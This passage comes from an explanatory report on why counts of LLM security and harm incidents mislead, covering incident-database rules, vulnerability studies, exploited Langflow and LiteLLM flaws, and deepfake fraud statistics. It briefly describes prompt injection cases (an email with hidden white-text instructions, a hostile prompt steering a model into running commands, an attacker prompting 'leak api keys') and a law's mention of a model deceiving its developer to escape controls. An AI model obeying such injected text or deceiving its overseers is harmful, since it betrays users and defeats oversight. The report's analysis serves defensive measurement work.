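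They also tried their method on 46 AI agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, and it reproduced 26% of the labels. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the good agreement on software advisories may not carry over to other material. An advisory names a product and describes a defect in technical language, while a news story about a deepfake may not mention which model made it. Shifat and colleagues' coders worked only on advisories, so their kappa is weak evidence of how often two people would agree about news stories.

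## Why can a count of incidents mislead?

Two people classifying incidents could agree on every label and still be wrong about which risk is biggest. They can count only the failures recorded in a database, and some kinds are much more likely to be recorded than others.

### Reports, events, rates and damage

Ranking risks by number of reports, number of events or total damage can put a different risk first each time. For the refund assistant, swearing led to the most reports, wrong answers were the most frequent events, and refund fraud did the most damage. A fourth measure, events per use, is the number of events, recorded or not, divided by the number of opportunities for failure, such as conversations.

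Suppose that in one year chatbots give 1,000 customers wrong answers that cost each customer $1,000 (risk A). That year, attackers also steal records through chatbots 100 times, and each theft costs $50,000 (risk B). Only 2% of A's events reach a public database, compared with 50% of B's, and each recorded event has one report. The table shows how the other events might go unrecorded.

| | Risk A: wrong answers | Risk B: stolen records |
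|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 100 |
| Events that somebody notices | 200 | 80 |
| Events that somebody makes public | 50 | 60 |
| Events that enter a database (reports) | 20 | 50 |
| Damage per event | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Total damage | $1 million | $5 million |

A had more events, but B had more reports and caused more damage. The risk with more reports was also the more expensive one here, but only by coincidence. If each wrong answer had cost $10,000, A would have caused $10 million of damage, and the reports could have been the same.

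An analyst who knew what percentage of events is reported for each risk could calculate the number of events, which would be 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 for the first and 50 / 0.5 = 100 for the second. In practice nobody knows these percentages, so the analyst has to guess them, and for a rarely reported risk the estimate depends almost entirely on the guess. Guessing 4% for A instead of 2% halves the estimate from 1,000 events to 500.

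Damage is even harder to estimate, because expensive events attract more attention. Suppose 990 of the wrong answers cost $500 each and the other ten cost $50,500 each, which still averages $1,000. If the 20 reports include all ten expensive cases, the average in the database is $25,500. Multiplying that by 1,000 events gives $25.5 million, about 25 times the true total of $1 million.

### From event to record

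A failure is counted only if somebody notices it. If a refund assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a kettle when she has 60, she may keep a kettle she could have returned and never learn of the mistake. A theft of records is more likely to be discovered, because thieves use or sell what they steal. Companies with good logs also find more of their own failures, so they can look less safe than competitors that keep no logs.

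Someone also has to make an incident public before it can be counted. A retailer that loses $400 to an email with instructions hidden in white text has little reason to announce it. An invented citation in a court filing is more likely to become public, because the other side gains by pointing it out and the judge's decision is usually public. This probably makes lawyers' errors look more common, compared with other people's, than they are.

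Suppliers have some control over which software flaws become public. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign an identifier to the organisation whose remit best fits the flaw, which is often the supplier. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or doesn't respond for 72 hours, a supervising body decides instead. But a supplier that finds a flaw on its own servers can fix it without telling anyone. The rules recommend disclosing flaws that could cause significant harm, but largely leave the judgment to the supplier. MITRE, which assigns identifiers as a last resort, publishes no records for undisclosed flaws.

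The event must also meet the database's admission rule, and these rules differ so much that two databases may have almost no events in common. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
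5. Is the evidence adequate?

Incident databases normally exclude hallucinations that nobody acted on, demonstrations of attacks, and routine downtime. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that did not qualify as incidents two years after the AI Incident Database opened. The paper introduces a separate category, "issues", for risks that have not yet led to an incident.

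CVE, by contrast, requires a flaw with a security impact but doesn't require that anyone was harmed. The OECD's monitor draws only on news articles, which language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. AIAAIC, the source of the harm records in Lambros and Wilson's analysis, is broader. The OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* describes it as covering incidents and controversies related to AI, algorithms and automation, so many of its entries don't involve language models.

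The next table applies three of these rules to events from earlier sections.

| Event | CVE | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a working attack with no known victim | Yes | Normally no | As a hazard, if in the news |
| An airline's chatbot misstates its refund policy and a passenger loses money | No | Yes | As an incident, if in the news |
| A script on the retailer's private approval page pays out $900 | Normally no | Yes, if a public source documents it | As an incident, if in the news |
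| The assistant's own filter stops the white-text email | No | Normally no | As a hazard at most |

The approval page gets no CVE identifier because the rules advise against assigning one to a product that was never publicly available. Many companies build LLM applications only for their own staff, so CVE has little information about those. The last row follows from Atherton and McGregor's rule that an event normally counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A transfer to a fraudster is a near miss if a bank clerk stops it, but not if a built-in safeguard works as designed and stops it. Heavily defended risks can therefore leave fewer records, which OWASP offers as an explanation for the low count of prompt injection.

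Other CVE Program rules reduce the counts for particular entries on the OWASP list. Bypassing a detection method that is "inherently imperfect" should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a prompt injection filter seems to fit that description. Flooding a service with requests shouldn't count either, although failing to install common defences may, so only part of the unbounded consumption entry qualifies. The rules also exclude general-purpose malicious code, which probably covers most packages that attackers publish under invented names. A low CVE count for any of these risks is therefore weak evidence that the risk is rare.

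Some collections define incidents broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a free dataset that maps its records to the OWASP list, counts disclosed vulnerabilities, published demonstrations and testers' findings as incidents, along with real breaches. It also has one entry for each probe in garak, a tool that tests models for weaknesses, so a simulated attack adds as much to the total as a real theft. The records have a category field, which lets users count the real-world cases separately.

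### Duplicates and labels

A count of incidents depends on how people decide which records in a database describe the same event. Atherton and McGregor attach later articles, lawsuits and official responses to the original incident. But they allow separate entries for a fraud campaign and one notable victim within it, so adding up entries can count the same harm twice.

The OECD's monitor groups articles into events automatically. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it will probably mistake later articles for a separate event. If thieves steal a retailer's customer records in March, and the customers sue in June and settle in October, the monitor could count three incidents. Harms that lead to long court cases would then look more common than harms that get only brief coverage. The monitor's daily output is also uncertain, because the OECD's description gives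 it as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another.

CVE has the reverse problem, because one record can stand for thousands of vulnerable applications. If several products share the same faulty code, they share one identifier, so a flaw in a popular framework such as LangChain counts once. If ten developers each make the same mistake independently, the CVE Program recommends ten identifiers. A count of CVE records therefore gives more weight to mistakes developers make independently than to those they inherit from shared code.

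*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* merges records that share a CVE identifier, a source number or a web address, or that have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. The merged record keeps the highest severity that any source gave. Using the highest rating is sensible when deciding what to patch, but it overstates the average severity of incidents.

The last step is labelling. Labelling incidents by cause instead of consequence changes the totals, as with the 100 shops that suffered the same attack, and can also change which risk ranks first. Suppose 18 of the 50 thefts reported under risk B began with prompt injection, 17 with excessive permissions and 15 with a compromised supplier. An analyst who labels by consequence counts 50 leaks and 20 wrong answers, so leaks rank first. If the analyst labels the thefts by cause, they split into groups of 18, 17 and 15, and the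 20 wrong answers become the largest group. A ranking should therefore not mix consequences such as "leaks" with causes such as "prompt injection".

### Why there are no rates

Even a perfect list of incidents would not give the chance that a particular use goes wrong, because that also requires the number of uses. Airlines have a comparable figure in the miles that passengers fly. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970 after adjusting for those miles. Without the adjustment, the growth in air travel would hide much of the improvement.

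There is no public equivalent for LLM applications. Developers sometimes announce how many people use a chatbot, but not how many emails refund assistants answer or how many database queries models write. In the example, if A's 1,000 events came from 10 million conversations, its rate is one in 10,000. B's rate would be ten times higher, at one in 1,000, if its 100 events came from 100,000 conversations, but a hundred times lower than A's if the same 100 events came from 100 million.

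The right denominator for an incident rate isn't obvious, either. If a manager makes one request and an agent works overnight to process 400 returns with 3,000 tool calls, a single wrong refund is one incident per request, per 400 returns or per 3,000 tool calls. Wrong answers should probably be divided by the total number of answers, while the number of attacks may depend more on how many attackers are trying.

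Trends in incident counts have the same problem. If incidents double in a year while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third. A change in collection methods can also affect the count. The OECD switched to language models for sorting articles in November 2024 and has been relabelling its older records to match, so a jump around that date may come from the new method. Atherton and McGregor point out that products can also change while keeping the same name. They advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

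A company can often do better with its own data, because it knows how many emails its assistant answered and can estimate the error rate from a random sample of replies.

### What each kind of evidence can estimate

| Evidence | What it can help estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability databases (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories, OSV) | Which flaws people find and disclose in published software | How often attackers use the flaws, and what victims lose |
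| Harm databases (AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, the OECD's monitor) | Which harms have happened, and how | How common each harm is |
| Bug bounties | Which flaws outsiders can find in a company's products | Accidents, and flaws the company doesn't pay for |
| Surveys of organisations | The share of organisations that know of a failure | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Developers' misuse reports | The methods of the people they caught | Misuse they missed, and misuse of other developers' models |
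| Court records | Who courts hold responsible, and for how much | Most small losses and private settlements |
| Expert votes | What practitioners worry about, including new risks | How often anything happens |

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, so the prices influence which flaws get reported and counted. If the company pays $10,000 for a way to run code and nothing for a false answer, researchers will look for ways to run code.

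Of the sources in the table, only surveys include a denominator, which is the number of organizations that answered. If 30 of 300 randomly chosen retailers say that a chatbot leaked customer data last year, about 10% of retailers know of such a leak. But a security company that surveys its own customers doesn't have a random sample. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as an incident, with some including blocked attacks and others only thefts.

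Expert votes can cover threats too new to appear in incident records, but experts can also overrate whatever they have recently read about. Lambros and Wilson identify availability, recency and anchoring to the previous year's list as biases in the OWASP vote. Their statistical correction of the incident counts adjusts for labelling errors but cannot account for events missing from the databases.

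Adding the sources together can count the same leak more than once, because it may appear in CVE, in a news archive and in a court judgment. The databases also record different details, which *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to combining them.

The overlap between two databases can still help estimate the total number of incidents. Biologists estimate fish populations by marking and releasing some fish, then checking what share of the next catch is marked. Similarly, if one database has 50 leaks, another has 40, and 20 appear in both, the first seems to contain half of all leaks (20 of 40), which suggests a total of about 100. This method assumes that the databases find incidents independently, but they often rely on the same news stories. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

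Many uses of incident reports don't require a count. For example, one well-documented case can be enough to prevent a repeat or discover a new risk, both of which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes among the uses of incident reports.

### Laws that require reports

Most of these records depend on somebody choosing to report an incident. In slides for a workshop on AI incident management, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggested a mandatory repository under US federal oversight, which would allow first-hand, validated reports. No such repository exists, but some laws already require companies to report certain events to an authority.

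Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A serious incident is one that leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
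- serious harm to property or the environment

This duty will have little effect for now. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A separate duty in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

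California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over one. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

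These duties should reduce the disclosure problem for rare and severe events, but they hardly apply to ordinary LLM applications. The retailer is not a frontier developer, and a refund assistant isn't normally a high-risk system, so neither law would require the retailer to report the stolen $400. Researchers also won't see the individual reports made under the Californian law, which exempts them from public records requests. The state's anonymised annual summaries begin only in 2027.

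The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, covers more everyday cases. A company must normally tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the retailer operated in the EU, this rule could apply to the email that sent Mrs Hall's address to a stranger. The regulation doesn't require companies to report a wrong answer about kettles, so a regulator's files would contain many more leaks than wrong answers even if wrong answers were far more common.

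## Which weaknesses appear most often in vulnerability disclosures?

Vulnerability databases are more likely to record mistakes in published code than other kinds of weakness. Three studies have counted their entries on LLM software. All three found mostly familiar programming errors, but the most common error differed between studies.

### Open-source advisories and the OWASP list

Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub Security Advisories, which are public notices about flaws in open-source packages. Each advisory lists the package, the affected versions, the severity and the CWE type. The search covered advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 and used words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". It found 295 advisories. About two thirds had a severity of high or critical, and a fifth had no fix when the team collected them.

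Keyword searches also pick up unrelated software. The 295 advisories covered 133 packages, but the researchers judged that 33 of these packages, with 35 advisories, were not LLM software. They drew 100 advisories at random from the other 260 and labelled them by hand with the 2025 OWASP list, with a kappa of 0.76 between two coders.

| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
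| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Insecure output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

These add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories have several labels. Supply chain is clearly first, but the order of the next four could easily have been different in another random sample.

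The supply chain label, given to 44% of the advisories, often covers ordinary mistakes, such as a service that doesn't require a login, rather than malicious code planted by attackers. Such a mistake becomes a supply chain problem for everyone who installs the package. But every GitHub advisory concerns software that other developers may install, so a coder could justify giving this label to nearly all 100. The 44% figure therefore depends heavily on how the coders understood the category.

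Ten of the 12 advisories labeled insecure output handling are also labeled prompt injection, and seven of those ten are also labeled excessive agency. Shifat and colleagues describe one of these seven, in which an attacker's prompt influences the values that a model passes to a tool, and the software sends those values to a function that runs commands without checking them properly first. If each advisory could have only one label and the coders had always preferred prompt injection, insecure output handling would have had at most two advisories.

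The coders marked advisories "miscellaneous" if they fit none of the ten categories. The paper doesn't report how many there were, but the labels in the table total only 136, while 63 advisories with one label and 37 with several would have at least 137. Judging by how often pairs of labels occur together, 15 to 20 advisories were miscellaneous, about as many as were labelled prompt injection.

### The coding mistakes underneath

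The next table shows the ten most common CWE types across all 295 advisories. The last column lists the OWASP labels that most often accompanied each type in the sample of 100, where the paper reports them.

| Coding mistake | Advisories out of 295 | Frequent OWASP labels in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 | Supply chain (5), excessive agency (3) |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 | Excessive agency (8), supply chain (5), prompt injection (5), insecure output handling (4) |
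| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 | Supply chain (5), data and model poisoning (4) |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 | Supply chain (9), excessive agency (5), insecure output handling (3) |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 | Prompt injection (4) |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 | – |
| Slow text-matching patterns (CWE-1333) | 14 | – |
| Allocating resources without limits (CWE-770) | 12 | Unbounded consumption (5) |
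| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 11 | – |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 | Supply chain (4) |

Deserialisation turns stored data back into something a program can use, and it is unsafe if loading the data can run code, as with a pickle file. Path traversal means making a program open a file outside its permitted folder, usually with a file name that contains `../`, which means "go up one folder".

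Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness specific to LLMs. All ten types also occur in software that doesn't use language models, so programmers can find many of these flaws with existing tools. Of the 11 sampled advisories that involved general command injection, eight also involved excessive agency. In those eight, the software contained a familiar coding mistake and also gave a model access to something that ran commands.

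The lack of a new weakness type may partly reflect how people fill in advisories. A correct CWE label can leave out the model's role, as with the spacy-llm flaw, and GitHub's form has no field to record it. The CWE counts would therefore be the same whether an attacker typed a command into a web form or prompted a model to write it.

### Why misinformation never appears

Shifat and colleagues say that the zero counts for misinformation and system prompt leakage may reflect limits in reporting. Misinformation falls outside what advisories cover, because each advisory describes a flaw in particular versions of a package, which developers can normally fix by installing a newer one. If the refund assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle when she has 30, the error doesn't come from a flaw in LangChain, and installing a new release wouldn't correct it.

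A faulty package can occasionally cause wrong answers, for example by fetching the wrong documents. But its developers would probably treat that as an ordinary bug unless it exposed private data or an attacker could exploit it. Reading 10,000 advisories instead of 100 would therefore show little more about how common misinformation is.

System prompt leakage has a similar problem. The retailer writes its own system prompt, so if the assistant reveals it, the flaw is usually in the retailer's application and not in an open-source package. Leakage could still appear in an advisory if a package exposed all its users' system prompts.

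### Flaws in 77 LLM projects

For *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues started with popular projects instead of a keyword search of advisories. They used CVE, GitHub, a bug bounty platform and security companies to collect 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects, excluding any reported before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then sorted the vulnerabilities by the part of an LLM system that each project provides.

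| What the project does | Projects | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and user interfaces | 21 | 210 |
| Logging and operations | 11 | 124 |
| Training models | 9 | 67 |
| Building agents | 12 | 41 |
| Retrieving documents | 2 | 21 |
| Serving models to users | 9 | 21 |
| Everything else | 13 | 45 |

Applications and interfaces have the most reported flaws, perhaps because they take input directly from users. A high total can also mean that researchers examined a project more closely. The two retrieval projects average more than ten reported flaws each and the 12 agent frameworks average between three and four, but this difference doesn't prove that retrieval software is less secure.

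By cause, 431 of the 529 flaws (81.5%) are conventional. Path traversal is the largest group with 121, followed by injection with 91 and poor access control with 76. Wang and colleagues classify the other 98 as specific to LLMs:

- 54 involve unsafe handling of resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. In 28 of these, the software can run hostile code while loading a model.
- 24 involve failure to check the model's output.
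- 16 affect the systems that teams use to manage LLM work, such as a flaw that let one organisation edit another's prompts.
- 4 affect training spread across several machines.

The 24 output flaws closely match insecure output handling. A hostile prompt leads to code or commands running in 11 cases, a malicious database query in five, file manipulation in four, and cross-site scripting in three. In the remaining case, an attacker can make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses.

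The boundary between conventional and LLM-specific flaws is somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues count the 16 management flaws as LLM-specific because of what the attacks affect, though they acknowledge that the attack methods are traditional. Without those 16, the LLM-specific share would fall from 18.5% to 15.5%. Under either count, more than 80% of the flaws are conventional.

The team also searched the internet for public copies of 21 of the projects. Of the 63,243 services that responded, 28,870 (45.6%) ran a version with at least one remotely exploitable flaw. Three products, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for about 92% of the vulnerable services. So a few flaws in popular software can matter more than many flaws in projects that few people use. The team inferred the flaws from version numbers, which can be misleading, and the results don't show how many services were attacked.

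### Flaws in the packages that models depend on

LLM projects also rely on a lot of general-purpose software. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built LLMSmith, examined the code repositories of 52 open-source models. They found 890 known vulnerabilities in the 482 Python packages the code imports.

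Denial of service, which means making software crash or stop responding, is the most common type, with 262 cases (29%). Two types of memory error come next, with 62 cases of reading or writing outside the permitted area and 53 of buffer overflow. Arbitrary code execution accounts for only 29 cases, but nine of those are critical, compared with one of the 262 denial-of-service flaws.

Three packages account for 71% of the 890 flaws: TensorFlow, a machine-learning library; Django, a framework for building websites; and Ansible, a tool for automating the management of computers. In 2021, the peak year, TensorFlow alone had 200 of the 239 flaws. The high count for denial of service therefore reflects the history of a few large packages, much of it from before ChatGPT's release. Cross-site scripting ranks only seventh here, though it was the most common type in an earlier study of Python packages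 generally.

A flaw in a package may not affect the model's software, because the software may never use the faulty part. The lookup also included flaws in versions that a repository may no longer use. Liu and colleagues checked the 33 repositories that specified package versions and found that 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version.

Maintainers fixed some less common flaws more often than the most common ones. The researchers found 79 accepted code changes that upgraded a package to remove a vulnerability. Seventeen addressed out-of-bounds memory errors and nine addressed remote code execution, but few addressed denial of service. The maintainers may reasonably have decided that a crash in a training script mattered less than an attacker running code on their machines.

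Half of the 890 flaws had existed for more than 56 months before disclosure. Many LLM frameworks are younger than that, so their current totals probably leave out flaws not yet found.

Counts of flaws also don't show how far each one can spread. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped the dependencies among 13,486 LLM-related packages and traced 180 vulnerabilities through them. One flaw in transformers, a widely used library for running models, could reach 1,336 other packages. That is again an upper limit, since many of those packages may not call the faulty code.

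### Why the three orders differ

The three main studies count different things.

| Study | What it counts | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | One year of GitHub advisories that mention LLM-related terms | Supply chain among OWASP labels; code injection among CWE types |
| Wang and colleagues | Flaws reported since November 2022 in 77 LLM projects | Applications and interfaces by component; path traversal among specific causes |
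| Liu and colleagues | Flaws of any age in packages that 52 model repositories import | Denial of service |

Suppose the refund assistant runs on an open-source framework, and a hostile email can make the model write a command that the framework then runs. Shifat and colleagues could label this flaw as prompt injection, insecure output handling and excessive agency. Wang and colleagues would give it one root cause, failure to check the model's output. Liu and colleagues would miss it unless one of their 52 repositories imported the framework.

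If a malformed file crashes TensorFlow, Liu and colleagues would count this as denial of service, even if the flaw dated from 2018. Wang and colleagues would exclude a flaw that old, and Shifat and colleagues would include a new one only if the advisory contained one of their keywords. Each choice is valid, but because they differ, the studies can't be combined into a single ranking.

Estimates of how common insecure output handling is vary widely with the method used. It accounts for 12% of the advisories coded by Shifat and colleagues, 4.5% of the flaws in the 77 projects, and 34 of the 2,888 flaws in AI components collected by Ma and colleagues, or about 1.2%. The 12% figure comes from a study that allows several labels and first removes software unrelated to LLMs. The 1.2% figure is the share of all flaws in a large collection, of every kind, that meet a strict definition.

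These studies also all examine open-source software, so they provide little evidence about closed products. For example, EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE identifier but would not appear in a list of flaws in open-source packages.

### Where bug hunters look

Many of the disclosures came through huntr, a bug bounty platform that specialises in AI software. Wang and colleagues credit it with 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities (66%), and Hu and colleagues with 148 of 180 (82%).

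These shares probably exaggerate huntr's role, because they show where each team got its record of a flaw, not necessarily who found it. The same flaw often appears on huntr, on GitHub and in CVE. When Hu and colleagues found duplicates, they preferred huntr's version because it had more detail about how to reproduce and fix the flaw. Wang and colleagues also removed hundreds of duplicates from GitHub and CVE but none from huntr.

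The platform's rewards still influence what the studies find. Bug hunters also prefer flaws they can demonstrate, for example by reading a forbidden file, which could be one reason path traversal is the most common weakness among the 529. A company that runs bug bounties benefits commercially when people believe AI software is full of flaws, although that doesn't make an individual report false.

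### Flaws that attackers have used

Most disclosed flaws come with no evidence that anyone has exploited them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists flaws known to have been exploited in a separate *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which had more than 1,300 entries by 2025 and covers all kinds of software. US federal agencies must deal with each new entry by a deadline.

Several of these warnings concern Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents by dragging boxes around a screen. In May 2025, CISA reported attacks on one flaw, CVE-2025-3248, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. The flaw let attackers run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The developers fixed it by requiring a login for the affected function.

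But Langflow also lets people publish workflows that anyone can run. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017*, the public route for running them accepted workflow data from visitors and ran any Python code in it. A researcher found this second flaw by studying the fix for the first, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Attackers began trying to exploit it within 20 hours of the public advisory in March 2026, before anyone had published a working exploit, and they stole keys and passwords. GCVE (2026) lists the flaw under code injection and missing authentication, two ordinary weaknesses that also appear in Shifat and colleagues' advisories.

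CISA listed two more Langflow flaws that summer. The first, listed in July, let a logged-in user run another user's workflow because Langflow didn't check who owned the workflow. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes an attacker who ran other people's workflows with the prompt "leak api keys", hoping to obtain the credentials stored in them. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) reports that the second, listed in August, again let strangers run code without logging in.

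For a company that builds its refund assistant with Langflow, the three code-execution flaws are supply chain flaws. They aren't cases of insecure output handling, because Langflow runs the attacker's own code and the attacker doesn't need to influence a model. The July case does involve a model, but only after an ordinary access control failure lets the attacker in.

LiteLLM, which gives applications a single connection to many models, is also on the list. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported its addition in September. LiteLLM had already suffered a supply chain attack in the narrower sense of deliberate tampering, unlike the Langflow flaws, which were programming mistakes. In March, attackers put malicious code into Trivy, a security scanner, and this probably helped them publish compromised copies of LiteLLM on PyPI.

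CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is incomplete. Flowise, another visual tool for building LLM applications, had a flaw that ran user input as JavaScript, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025). In September 2025, CISA noted only a proof of concept in that record. By April 2026, another tracker had recorded successful exploitation, but the flaw was still missing from CISA's catalogue, according to *CVE-2025-59528* (2026) from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

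A listing in CISA's catalogue also doesn't show how many victims there were or what they lost. Each flaw has one entry, no matter how many organisations attackers used it against. The Hacker News describes one attacker who tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by letting an AI agent choose among them. The agent tried a Langflow flaw, failed because of the target's settings, and then looked for flaws in other products.

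## Which harms appear most often in records of damage done?

Entries in harm databases, unlike those in vulnerability databases, start with a news story or a lawsuit about something that went wrong. In the AI Incident Database, fraud is now the largest group of cases, and most of it relies on a faked voice, face or picture. Little of it seems to exploit a flaw in an LLM application.

### Fraud in the AI Incident Database

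The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026). The incidents involve all kinds of AI, from robotaxis to chatbots. MIT researchers built a tracker that uses a language model to classify each incident, based on reports about it, into one of the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The tracker contains 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) breaks down a slightly smaller export of the same data.

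| MIT domain | Incidents | Share of 1,498 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The first domain covers people who deliberately use AI to harm others, including by spreading disinformation. In an older snapshot of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Incidents with malicious actors made up 35% of the snapshot, which implies a total of about 1,200. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation therefore accounted for roughly 27% of all incidents, more than any of the other six domains.

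Malicious actors' lead is also recent. They accounted for 57% of incidents from 2025. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026, in TIME) reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often before 2023. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than all three combined. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

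The share of incidents caused by a system's lack of capability fell between 2021 and 2025, but AI systems did not necessarily fail less often. If failures stayed at 100 a year while frauds rose from 50 to 200, the failures' share would drop from 67% to 33%. Some of the growth in fraud reports may also come from journalists paying more attention. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise in incidents.

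The news site Cybernews sorted the 2025 cases separately and got a similar result. TechRound reports that Cybernews found 346 cases, slightly fewer than Stanford's total, probably because editors kept adding 2025 events. Deepfakes appeared in 179 cases (52%) and fraud in 132 (38%). Of the frauds, 107 used a deepfake and 25 (7% of all cases) did not. In total, 204 cases (59%) involved a deepfake, fraud or both.

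Fraud and deepfakes shouldn't be ranked against each other, because fraud is a purpose and a deepfake is a technique. In Cybernews's count, 60% of deepfakes were used for fraud. Surfshark, a company that sells online privacy tools, combined the AI Incident Database with records from the company Resemble.AI and found that fraud accounted for only 31% of deepfake incidents since 2017. Sexually explicit content made up 23% and political deepfakes 22%. Surfshark counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025 alone, while Cybernews counted 179 for the whole year. The AI Incident Database therefore seems to miss most reported deepfakes, and fraud may be overrepresented among those it includes.

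Errors by the language model that assigns the MIT domains could also affect the shares. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models' classifications of ten incidents with the agreed answers of two people. Several models agreed with those answers about as well as the two people had agreed with each other. But with ten incidents, a single changed label moves the agreement on domains by ten percentage points, so the test is too small to show how accurate the table above is. The order of the table's first two rows is probably right, because system failures would overtake malicious actors only if more than a fifth of the cases assigned to malicious actors belonged in other categories.

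### What the editors added in 2026

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. An earlier roundup by Atherton groups the 109 added between February and April. The categories changed slightly between the two, so the table merges a few of the smaller groups.

| Group | February–April | May–July | Share of all 257 |
|---|---|---|---|
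| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 22 | 27 | 19% |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 | 16% |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 | 11% |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 9% |
| Sexual images and abuse | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| AI agents and cyberattacks | 12 | 11 | 9% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dependence | 9 | 11 | 8% |
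| Police, public services and civil rights | 7 | 8 | 6% |
| Jobs, prices, profiling and gambling | 3 | 5 | 3% |

Scams are the largest category in both periods, but they make up about a fifth of incidents, well below the 38% that Cybernews found for 2025. This is probably mainly because Cybernews put each case under every category that fitted, while Atherton mostly used one. A deepfake of a politician recommending an investment, for example, could count as fraud, political misinformation or damage to his reputation.

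Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of how often harms occur. For example, reports of fake media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards in time, and Kosovo accounted for 14 of the 25 political incidents from May to July (second row). Without those 14, the political group would fall from second place to a tie for sixth.

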